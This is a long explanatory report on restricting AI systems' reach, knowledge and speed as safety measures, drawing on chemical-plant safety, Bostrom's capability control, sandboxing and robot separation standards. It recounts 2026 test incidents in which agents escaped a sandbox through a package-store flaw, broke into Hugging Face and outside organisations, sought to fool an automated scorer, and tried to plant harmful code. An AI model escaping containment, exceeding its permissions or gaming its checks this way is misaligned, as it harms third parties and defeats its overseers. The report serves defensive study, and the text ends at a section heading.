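# Limits as safety features in AI systems

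## The question, its terms and its origins

People who build and run AI systems routinely restrict them. A company lets an assistant draft emails but not send them, runs a coding agent on a machine without an internet connection, or removes papers on dangerous pathogens from a model's training data. Such restrictions are called limits (or bounds), and they can apply to what a system does, senses, knows, computes or consumes. Some researchers regard deliberately imposed limits as safety features, which are supposed to make a system safer and give people better grounds for relying on it. Sceptics reply that a limit mostly makes the system weaker and less useful, and that a capable system or a careless owner will find a way round it anyway.

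The dispute became practical once developers began to sell agents, which are AI systems that act on files, accounts and machines instead of only producing text for a person to read. A person using a chatbot can catch a bad answer before acting on it, but an agent may act without anyone checking first, so what it can access matters much more.

### Capability, propensity and trust

A system's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is what it tends to do with that capability. A locksmith, for example, is capable of burglary but probably has very little propensity for it. Limits are meant to restrict capability, whereas much of the safety work on current models is meant to change propensity. Developers reward a model for answers that people rate well, or have it criticise its own drafts against written principles, and it learns to refuse harmful requests. The model often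 keeps the ability to do what it refuses, which is why a cleverly worded prompt can still bring it out.

Limits also differ in whether they are outside the model or part of it. An external limit works through permissions, a network barrier or a chip. A built-in limit might be knowledge the model never acquired, or a network with too few layers for a long calculation in one pass. An administrator can lift an external limit in a minute, sometimes by accident, but can also check it without knowing anything about the model. Lifting a built-in limit usually requires retraining the model or supplying what it lacks from outside. Confirming that a built-in limit exists requires testing the model, and the tests can miss things.

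Being harmless also differs from being trustworthy. A pocket calculator can do almost no harm, but few people would call it trustworthy in any rich sense, because nobody entrusts it with anything beyond sums. Patients have good grounds to rely on a surgeon, even though she could kill any of them. Trustworthiness requires that a system do its job and that others have reason to expect it to keep doing so when the stakes rise, and being unable to do much harm is at most a part of that.

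### Bounded rationality, a different idea with a similar name

The word "bounded" was already used in economics. In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon objected to the textbook model of an agent who surveys every option and picks the best one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) recount in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* that Simon saw people as organisms with limited computational powers and introduced the term "bounded rationality" for decisions made under those limits. Someone looking for a flat, for example, views a handful and takes one that is good enough instead of comparing every flat in the city. Such shortcuts save effort but lead to systematic errors. In one experiment, people judged it more probable that a woman named Linda was a bank teller and a feminist activist than that she was a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

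Simon described limits that every real agent has. The safety proposal is to add limits deliberately, and Simon's description does not by itself support it, because boundedly rational agents can still do harm. Every fraudster and dictator in history was boundedly rational. An AI system on finite hardware is also bounded, but its bound may be far above the level of capability at which it could do damage. Safety depends on where the bound is relative to a particular harm, which Simon's theory was never meant to determine.

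### What you don't have can't leak

A closer ancestor comes from the chemical industry. In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the British company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to Dennis Hendershot in CEP (2012), a magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Kletz asked whether plants needed such large quantities of toxic or flammable material, or such high temperatures and pressures. Engineers at the time usually took the hazard as given and added equipment to control it. Kletz wanted them to remove it where they could. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* quotes his definition of inherently safer design, "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment".

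Two disasters made people take the idea seriously. At Flixborough in England in 1974, a plant for oxidising cyclohexane leaked and the vapour cloud exploded. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that only a little of the raw material reacted on each pass, so the plant kept a large stock of hot, flammable liquid circulating under pressure. Ten years later, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a plant at Bhopal in India. The plant made this intermediate in one step and used it up in another, and storing it was convenient but unnecessary. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the operators had used it as they made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank.

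Kletz named four strategies: intensification, substitution, attenuation and limitation of effects. Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* records that the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, later put them into plainer words. That version is now the usual one. The engineers had chemicals in mind and drew no parallel with AI, so the rough one in the right-hand column below is this report's own.

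| Rule | Example from a plant | Nearest counterpart in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Purify helium over silica gel, which cannot burn, instead of carbon | A narrow model in place of a general one |
| Minimise | Use up a toxic intermediate as the plant makes it | Fewer permissions and less data within reach |
| Moderate | Dilute or refrigerate a hazardous material | A cap on how fast or how often the system acts |
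| Simplify | Move two valves together so that one person can work both | No tools or connections that the task does not need |

Inherent safety ranks highest on a scale of safety measures. Next are passive measures, which work without anything having to switch on; then active ones, such as alarms and automatic controls; and finally procedural ones, such as training and rules. Kletz illustrates the scale with fire. A water spray is active because someone or something must turn it on, and the valves may stick. Insulation is passive, but a maintenance crew can take it off and forget to put it back. A material that does not burn is inherently safe against fire. In AI, a rule that staff must read an agent's output before using it is procedural, and a program that scans the output is active. A network barrier is passive at best, because someone can reconfigure it. A machine with no network hardware,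 or a model that never learned the dangerous facts, comes closest to inherent safety.

Another of Kletz's examples shows an ideal limit. A waterworks that controls acidity with sulphuric acid can overdose the supply if the controls fail, but one that uses carbon dioxide cannot, because the excess will not dissolve. Chemistry sets this limit, so a broken sensor or a malicious operator cannot change it.

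The engineers hedged the idea. Kletz called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". CEP adds that a process is inherently safer only with respect to a specific hazard, and that a change which reduces one hazard may increase another. Sometimes the dangerous property is also the useful one, as with petrol, which must burn to work as a fuel. That last point applies almost unchanged to AI, since the same skill at finding security holes can be used to fix them or to break in.

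The analogy is weaker in two other places. First, Kletz's rules often saved money, because smaller stocks need smaller equipment, and he still complained of slow progress. A limit on an AI system will more often have a downside for its owner. Second, a sufficiently capable AI system might look for weak spots in its limits, which a stored chemical such as methyl isocyanate cannot do.

### From boxing to stunting

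Before the idea had a settled name in AI, some writers discussed it in terms of "oracles", confined systems that can only answer questions. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Stuart Armstrong argued that an oracle is strictly safer than an unconfined general AI but still not particularly safe, because people are vulnerable to traps and social engineering and may come to depend on it.

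The standard terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on machines that greatly exceed human intellect. John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter, published by IEET, starts as Bostrom does, with a familiar problem in economics. Someone who hires an agent to find a house cannot easily check how hard the agent looked, and the agent cares more about the fee than about the house. Bostrom thinks the makers of an advanced AI face a similar problem with their system, with far more at stake. He divides the remedies into motivation selection, which shapes the system's goals, and capability control, which restricts what it can do. He insists that whichever is used must be in place before the system becomes superintelligent.

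Capability control in his sense covers four methods. One, boxing, restricts the channels between the system and the world, in the extreme case to a teletype that prints only "yes" or "no". Another uses tripwires, which are tests and detectors. Developers shut the project down if these show, say, that the system has tried to communicate outside its box or that a skill is improving suspiciously fast. A third, stunting, limits the system itself with slow hardware, little memory or restricted data.

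Unlike the other methods, incentive methods hardly count as limits by the definitions above, since they work only through what the system wants. In Bostrom's most detailed version, the system values nothing but secret strings of numbers, which its keepers hand over one at a time. The first is worth 99 percent of all the satisfaction it can ever get, the second 99 percent of what then remains, and so on, so the system would gain little from a long-range plot to secure the later strings. If misbehaving always carries at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next string, and cooperating carries less than 1 percent, the system does best to cooperate. Bostrom doubts that this would suffice, since the system might, for instance, come to distrust the people who hold the strings.

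Stunting comes closest to the modern proposals. Bostrom objects that a system stunted too much is just more dumb software, while one stunted too little is smart enough to overcome the handicap. He has a similar worry about withholding data. A developer might give a system only facts about peptide chemistry (the chemistry of short protein chains) and assume it knows nothing else, but a powerful enough mind could infer a great deal from a dataset that looks narrow, or work things out by reasoning alone.

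How serious the dilemma is depends on whether there is a usable range between the two errors and whether developers can find it. Bostrom thinks the balance could be tricky to strike, but he does not claim that no balance exists. *Superintelligence* also tends to treat ability as a single quantity that can be turned up or down. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 13* asks whether an AI with many separate capabilities at different levels would be easier or harder to limit by the right amount. One participant thought it would be easier because developers would have many more settings to choose from. That seems right for a system with a fixed job, since a developer can remove any capability the job does not use. Having separate capabilities to adjust helps much less when the job itself needs broad ability.

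### Later versions of the proposal

Trazzi and Yampolskiy built on stunting with what they call artificial stupidity, which means deliberately limiting an AI so that it matches a human's ability at a task. The practice began outside AI safety. Chatbot programmers added typing errors to make their programs seem human, and game designers have computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot so that the player notices the attack. Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose using such limits to make an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth, safer. They would keep its memory and computing power at or below estimates for the human brain and build in human cognitive biases.

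Some of those biases would work as limits. A system with the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things take, would plan a takeover badly. Others, such as deference to authority or a preference for the status quo, are really propensities, and the safety they provide lasts only as long as the system keeps them. The paper acknowledges that capping hardware is not enough, because a system may use its operations far more efficiently than a brain does, or buy more computing power online. It adds that fully specifying the limits of human thought would be as hard as building a machine that passes for human in unrestricted conversation. The authors also concede that general intelligence may be impossible under such tight constraints, and that their design offers no route to a safe superintelligence. Those concessions come very close to Bostrom's dilemma, but from people who want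 to build such a system.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, starts from the weakness of the alternative. Training and written rules try to tell a system what it should do, and Young argues that no such instruction can be complete. Let O stand for the truth about whether something is harmful and H(O) for its entropy, which measures, in bits, how uncertain the matter is. Let I stand for the specification the AI has received. The information that the specification carries about harm, written I(O; I), then satisfies

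I(O; I) < H(O).

Young's inequality, I(O; I) < H(O), states that rules never capture the full meaning of "harm". By definition, I(O; I) equals H(O) minus the uncertainty that remains once the specification is known, so the inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty remains. Young assumes this by treating harm as an external and ambiguous concept. The assumption is plausible, but nearly all of the result comes from it. Young also shows that even a simplified form of checking one's own interpretation of a rule is computationally intractable in the worst case.

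Software guides what a machine should do, and the constructive half of Young's proposal adds hardware that limits what it can do. The hardware would bound the machine's speed, force and reach regardless of the state of its software, much as a circuit breaker trips on excess current whatever the program is doing, and persuasion could not override it. Young presents this as a complement to training for embodied AI such as robots, and as work in progress, with a conceptual framework but no tested device. The approach also requires a danger that an instrument can measure, such as excess current, speed or force, and no instrument measures the harm in a paragraph of text.

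By 2026 the idea had reached the mainstream. A scientific meeting in Singapore that May produced a consensus on research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its section on hazardous capabilities treats three properties as risky in combination: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many domains it covers) and intelligence (how good it is at its tasks). Systems with all three are the hardest to align or control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but neither general nor autonomous. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. A future self-driving car better than any human driver would have autonomy and intelligence, but the contributors consider the risk of losing control of it negligible because it can do nothing but drive.

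Each property has its own kind of limit. Sandboxing restricts autonomy by running a system in a closed computing environment. Machine unlearning restricts generality by suppressing what a model can do in a chosen domain, such as work with dangerous pathogens. To limit intelligence, the contributors advise matching the model to the job, since much of what people ask of chat systems does not need the best model available. They admit that such methods are not always reliable, or competitive in practice. The self-driving car is safe only in a narrow sense, which chemical engineers would recognise as safety with respect to one hazard. It will not seize control of anything, but it could still run someone over.

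### The argument step by step

These proposals rest on one short inability argument, meaning an argument that a system is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it wanted to. "Wants" is shorthand for whatever the system's behaviour tends towards.

1. A harm of a given size needs certain means.
2. The limit keeps the system below those means.
3. The limit holds whatever the system wants.
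4. So the harm cannot occur.

Suppose a firm worries that an office agent might pass customer records to an outsider. The agent needs the records for its work, so the firm cuts its outgoing connection. The means of leaking the records are access to them and a channel out, and the limit removes the channel.

Premise 1 is false if the harm could happen by a route that nobody listed, and it is hard to show that a list is complete. For example, an employee might paste the agent's report, including the records, into an email. In Bostrom's example, a computer sealed in a room without a transmitter might still generate radio waves by moving electrons around in its processor, so the room would have to block radio as well.

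Premise 2 is false if the limit restricts the wrong thing or is incomplete. The barrier may leave a channel open by letting software updates through. If the limit is on skill or knowledge, the developers may have underestimated the system because their tests never brought out its full ability, or the system may infer the facts they withheld. It may also get the missing means from a person or another AI system. The premise can also become false without any change to the limit, if better tools elsewhere make the harm easier to cause.

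Premise 3 fails when the limit depends on the system's cooperation. An instruction not to send data doesn't count as a limit in this sense, however reliably the agent obeys it. Premise 3 also fails if the agent can edit the barrier's settings or persuade someone who can. Owners also lift limits for their own reasons, for instance because the agent would be more useful with a connection.

If all three premises hold, the conclusion follows, but only for this system and this harm. An outsider might still steal the records by other means, and the agent might still garble them. Nor can anyone be certain of the premises. If we should be 95 percent confident in each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, we should be about 86 percent confident in all three together. That may be enough when the harm is a misplaced customer list but far too little when it is a pandemic.

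## Limits on reach

A system's reach is the set of things it can change through tools, networks, machines or people. The firm that cut its office agent's outgoing connection was limiting that agent's reach. Computer security has used such limits for fifty years, but AI agents have recently strained them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute each reported that agents had acted against outsiders during tests.

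### How developers restrict reach

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the basic rule of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. They meant the rule to guard against accidents as much as attacks. A payroll program that cannot open the medical files cannot damage them, whatever bugs it contains. The operating system enforces the rule by checking requests against a list of permissions, so the protection fails if the list grants too much or a program can bypass the check.

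Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because their tasks change. An agent may book a flight and then reconcile invoices, and permissions that cover both jobs are broader than either one needs. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) therefore want permissions to follow the current task, with explicit authorisation for any increase. They find that official guidance in the United States, China and Singapore is converging on least privilege, although it is not yet enforceable regulation. In their division of responsibilities, the developer builds the permission checks, whoever deploys the agent configures them, and the cloud provider supplies isolated machines. Convenience, however, encourages users to grant broader permissions. Without isolation, OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs with its user's own permissions, and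 Huawei Cloud had to warn its customers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

An allow-list names the tools that an agent may call, and the program that carries out the agent's requests refuses everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured this arrangement because a forgotten entry blocks a legitimate request, which users will report, rather than causing a breach. How much the list restricts the agent depends on what each tool can do. A tool that runs any command makes the rest of the list almost irrelevant. Even a tool for fetching web pages sends information to the receiving server, since every request includes what the agent asked for.

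An agent may act more or less freely inside a sandbox. The operating system can enforce the sandbox's boundaries, but a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, provides stronger isolation. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic argues that a sandbox for a coding agent must close off both files and the network, because a compromised agent could use either one to get around the restriction on the other. The boundaries hold only if the software enforcing them has no usable flaw, and any service the agent can reach from inside must be as secure as the sandbox itself.

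Developers can also separate advice from execution, so that the agent proposes an action and a person or another program carries it out. Account permissions enforce the separation because the agent never has the password. The safeguard then depends on the judgement of whoever carries out the action, and a clerk who approves two hundred payments a day will probably stop reading them. OpenAI offers its customers a version in which a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. Fatigue doesn't affect the second model, but it may miss the same problems as the model it reviews.

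A robot's reach depends partly on how far it can move and how much force it can apply. Fences and mechanical stops keep an arm inside its workspace, and a solid steel stop works even if the software fails. Limits on motor torque cap how hard the arm can press. The international specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) lists maximum contact forces and pressures for different parts of the human body, so that people can work beside a robot without a fence. Speed rules complement these limits. A force that is harmless from a padded gripper is dangerous from one holding a knife, so somebody has to reassess the force cap whenever the robot gets a new tool.

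### A coding agent, one permission at a time

Suppose a company lets an agent work on its online shop's software. At first the agent can only read the code and answer programmers' questions. Later the company lets it edit files and run programs on a test machine. Finally the company connects that machine to the internet so the agent can look things up and install packages, which are code that other people have published.

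| Access | What the company gains | Harms that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Explanations of the code, suggested fixes | Bad advice that a programmer follows; passwords from the code turning up in answers |
| Read and write | Finished fixes, automatic testing | Deleted or corrupted files; security holes in the shop; altered tests that hide them |
| Read, write and network | New packages, current documentation | Leaked code and customer data; hostile instructions picked up from web pages; attacks on other people's machines |

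Permissions interact, so together they can allow more harm than the sum of what each allows alone. Leaking data, such as the office agent's customer records, requires both access to the data and a way to send it out. A hostile web page can do far more damage if the agent reading it can also change the shop's code.

A network connection makes damage harder to reverse. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't recall a customer list once it has leaked. The connection also exposes strangers to harm when they never agreed to take part.

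The company could stop at the second step and have a programmer download packages for the agent, which would take a little time whenever the agent needed something new. Companies probably grant network access more often to avoid small, recurring delays like this than because they have carefully weighed the risk.

### The confinement problem

Even the read-only agent produces output, which can leak the data it reads. *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, published in 1973 by the computer scientist Butler Lampson, describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough. For instance, the owner must receive a bill for the service, and the amount can encode information. A program can even signal by how heavily it loads the machine, if another program is measuring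 the load. Lampson called routes like this last one, which nobody built for communication, "covert channels".

The strictest remedy Lampson considered is total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program. Few useful programs can work that way, so he also allowed a confined program to call others, provided that each one is either trustworthy or confined as well.

Restricting a system's output reduces how much information it can pass out. If a system may answer only yes or no, and the timing of its answers reveals nothing, each answer carries at most one bit, and n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases. Ten answers distinguish at most 1,024, far too few to leak a customer database. But even one bit can have serious consequences, since a single "yes" can approve a drug or a missile launch. Any useful program has to output something, and that output can influence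 what people do.

The people who read a system's output are therefore part of its reach. If a bank's staff follow an AI adviser's recommendations without checking them, the adviser can move as much money as the staff can, even with no access to any account. Armstrong's warning that people may come to depend on an oracle applies here, because a confined system's reach grows as people trust it more, even if no one changes a setting. Readers can reduce that reach by checking the output independently, but this takes up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

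### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it had switched off the filters that block such work in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal store of software packages that had access to the internet.

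The agents got past this limit by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package store. They had internet access from July 8. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

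Three outside researchers, from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, reconstructed what the agents did. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part despite recognising that it was outside their task. The version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, also describes an agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

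The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. The agents believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

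Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. The chronology that OpenAI published bears this out:

- By May 26 agents in a training run had reached the internet through the package store, and around that time an internal team saw signs of it.
- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that they did not need to stop the run.
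- On July 4 the store broke down under the agents' activity. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.
- Testing resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face made it public. It then disabled the test, at first blocked all outgoing connections from that research environment, and later removed the package store from it. By July 25 it had also stopped all training and use of the research model. The new design puts separate network barriers around each sandbox and around the whole cluster of machines.

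Only OpenAI has explained why the barrier failed. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with unusually good access to transcripts, but the company could redact non-public information, and the agreed scope excluded how well its safeguards worked. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of the state of the sandbox.

### Anthropic's open door

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, six of these runs (about one in 23,500) had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, in three incidents.

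The models' exercise was to find secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. Someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it open to the internet, so no agent had to break out. Once outside, the models needed only "basic techniques", according to Anthropic, as quoted in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. In *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, Paganini (2026) reports that the three versions of Claude involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

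The earliest incident dates from April, and nobody appears to have checked the barrier for about three months afterwards. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international register of AI incidents, lists the consequences as a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes.

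### The British tests with the internet on

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, deliberately gave seven models internet access and ran them without filters against cyber misuse while they tried to solve a security challenge (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). AISI found that agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 percent. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst of them was an attempt to plant harmful code in open-source software, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

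The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper that the programmer Willison quotes on his weblog. AISI was unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. The activity ran from July 25 to July 28, and AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second tester disclosed cases on the same day, and that some attempts across the two sets of tests succeeded.

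AISI deliberately left out the network barrier, so its runs test how models behave without one and can't show whether one would have held. The 8 percent applies to hacking exercises with the filters off, so nobody should expect the same rate when an agent is sorting invoices. The runs do show that such tests need a network barrier, at least for some models.

### Weak limits or weak construction?

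Much of the trouble came from badly built barriers. In Anthropic's case, people misconfigured the tests, and a working barrier might well have stopped models that used only basic techniques. At OpenAI, many workloads shared a single credential for the package store, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege. The setup also broke Lampson's rule, because the confined agents could call the store, which was neither confined nor secure enough to trust. Copying the necessary packages into the sandbox beforehand would have removed the route that the agents took.

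Construction explains only part of the failure. OpenAI's network controls refused the connection when an agent that had already gained control of its virtual machine tried to reach the internet directly. The agent instead got out through the store, using a previously unknown flaw in a service that OpenAI had repaired only days before. A more careful team would have left fewer such openings, but it could not have patched a flaw it did not know about. Every service that makes a sandbox useful also adds software in which a model might find another flaw. A barrier made of complex software can therefore weaken as models improve, even if nobody changes it, whereas a machine with no network hardware does not have this problem.

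OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and that defences should overlap. Two barriers that each fail once in a hundred attempts will fail together once in ten thousand if their failures are independent. But if both barriers let traffic through to the same package store, one flaw in the store defeats both, and the second barrier adds very little. OpenAI's separate network layers are an improvement only to the extent that they don't share a weak point of this kind.

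The incidents also bear on how far safety should depend on limits alone. OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. These results are preliminary and come from a company with an interest in them, and instructions do not physically prevent anything. Still, AISI found no unsanctioned action by five of the seven models it tested, though they had the same internet connection as the other two. This comparison is only suggestive, because it depends on how many runs each model had, but it fits the view that a model's propensity to take such actions matters a great deal once a barrier is down.

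The case for cutting the connection completely during dangerous tests is now strong, because the main drawback is having to prepare everything in advance. The choice is harder for owners of working agents. OpenAI could remove the package store from its research environment and keep testing, but a company that uses an agent to install and update packages cannot remove that access without giving up some of the agent's work.

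## Limits on speed of action

A company whose agent has to install packages can't cut it off from the package store, but it can make the agent work slowly enough for people to keep up. The speed that matters here is the agent's speed relative to its overseers. Once an agent starts doing damage, someone has to notice and then someone has to stop it, and the damage continues in the meantime:

harm before the stop ≤ maximum rate of harm × (time to notice + time to stop)

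If an agent changes 20 files a minute, and a programmer takes 15 minutes to notice that the changes are wrong and another 5 to halt the agent, it can spoil up to 400 files. At one change a minute, it could spoil only 20. Faster oversight limits the damage just as well, since the faster agent also spoils at most 20 files if someone stops it within a minute.

The rate in this relation is a rate of harm, which is harder to cap than a rate of actions because a single action may correct a spelling mistake or delete a database. An agent limited to one command a minute can write a script that makes a thousand changes and run it with one command. A useful cap therefore also restricts the size of each action, such as the number of records a command may alter or the sum a payment may move. The relation also assumes that the damage doesn't cause further damage. If a malicious program copies itself and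 the number of copies doubles every minute, there will be about a million copies after 20 minutes.

Companies usually enforce such a cap with a rate limiter, a program between the agent and its tools that holds back requests above a quota. The limiter fails if the agent has another route to the same tools, or if it can open several accounts that each get their own quota. Slowing the chips that run the model would also slow its actions, but it would slow the model's reasoning too.

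A company can hold every action in a queue for a fixed time before it takes effect, instead of capping the rate. With a wait of 25 minutes, the agent can still submit 20 changes a minute, and a programmer who needs 20 minutes to notice and stop a bad batch will stop it before any of it goes live. But this only works if the harm is visible in advance and the agent can keep working without seeing results. An agent hunting for a bug, for example, has to know whether its last change worked before it tries the next one.

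### Robots that share a floor with people

Industrial robotics has the most mature version of this calculation. The specification that lists maximum contact forces, ISO/TS 15066, also lets a robot work near people without a fence if sensors track how far away they are. ISO (2025) has since revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, and The Robot Report notes that the revision takes in the specification's former requirements for collaborative robots. The robot must slow down or stop when a person comes closer than the protective separation distance:

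Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

In *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) calculated this for a robot arm moving at 2.5 metres per second and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second. Their results imply that the robot needs half a second to react and another half second to stop. The last column below applies the same figures to a robot moving at a fifth of the speed, and conservatively keeps the braking distance the same.

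| Term | Meaning | Robot at 2.5 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.60 m | 1.60 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.07 m | 0.07 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it | left out | left out |
| Zd | Error in the measured position of the person | left out | left out |
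| Zr | Error in the measured position of the robot | left out | left out |
| Sp | Required distance | 2.92 m | 1.92 m |

Making the robot five times slower shortens the distance by only about a third, because most of it comes from the person, who keeps walking at the same pace. Cutting the reaction time from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds would shorten it more, to 1.28 metres for the fast robot. Of the terms the example leaves out, the robot's position error is negligible (typically 0.1 millimetres, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*), but C and Zd can matter.

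The 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for placing light curtains and similar guards around machines, sets the safety distance at S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, according to Motion and Mechatronics. K is the speed of the approaching body, T is the time the machine takes to stop, and the other two terms allow for reach and for further uncertainties. If K is 2 metres per second and the machine takes 0.3 seconds to stop, K × T is 60 centimetres.

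Two features of the robot rules would carry over well to software. First, observer systems outside the robot do the monitoring, so the robot doesn't have to determine whether it is too close to a person (Marvel and Norcross, 2016, *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*). Second, the calculation has to use worst-case delays, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. A calculation based on the average reaction time would not protect someone who walks in when the reaction is slower than average.

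The rules slow production, so people look for ways to relax them. Himmelsbach and colleagues wanted robots to stop slowing down for driverless carts, which the sensors treat as people. They propose using a thermal camera to class anything above 24 °C as human and dropping Sh from the formula for everything else, which cuts the distance by more than half. A limit that depends on recognising the dangerous case fails if the system misses that case. Here, mistaking a person for a cart would let the robot come much too close, whereas mistaking a warm cart for a person would only slow it unnecessarily. One of the two cameras they tested could not reliably tell a person from the background beyond 2 metres.

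### Oversight of coding agents

Software agents do not yet have an equivalent standard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) takes a step towards one by applying hazard analysis from other safety-critical industries to a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent. One of its methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The paper lists eight hazards, including an agent that acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.

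They derive three requirements from this hazard. Detection and intervention must be faster than any safety-relevant action the agent takes. If the company finds that oversight has fallen behind, it must slow the agent or hold back its output until oversight catches up. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the agent, audit everything it did during the gap and change the design before restarting it.

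A command that deletes a directory takes less than a second, which is too fast for a person to notice and interrupt. For actions like this, a company would have to require approval beforehand or rely on an automatic check.

Current practice seems to be far from that. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public documents, mostly those of Anthropic and OpenAI, a person reviews a suspicious case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. At 20 file changes a minute, an agent could make 600 changes in that time, before anyone begins to stop it. The delay is longer if the monitor runs only after a session ends, because some agents work for hours or a whole day. The company may then have merged the code before the warning arrives.

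Stopping can also take longer than expected. The alert may wait in a queue, or staff may need permission before they can shut the agent down. Other automated systems may have picked up the code by then, and programs the agent started may keep running after it stops. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents name someone who may widen a model's deployment early, but nobody with a matching power to restrict it. Each company may well have such a person. If not, working out who is allowed to stop the model adds to the delay.

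The time it takes to notice a bad change can depend on the agent's speed. Suppose reviewers can check 15 changes an hour and the agent produces 20. After an eight-hour day they have a backlog of 40, so the latest change will wait two hours and 40 minutes for its review, and the wait grows every day. Slowing the agent to 15 changes an hour reduces the number of bad changes per hour and stops the backlog from growing. The reviewers could skim to keep up, but they would miss more bad changes.

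Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and say they have not confirmed that any of these hazards occurs in practice. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that delays can be far longer than 30 minutes. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents about nine days after it began. A single agent limited to one action a minute could have taken almost 13,000 actions in that time, so a speed limit would have achieved little without faster detection.

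### Christiano's low-stakes argument

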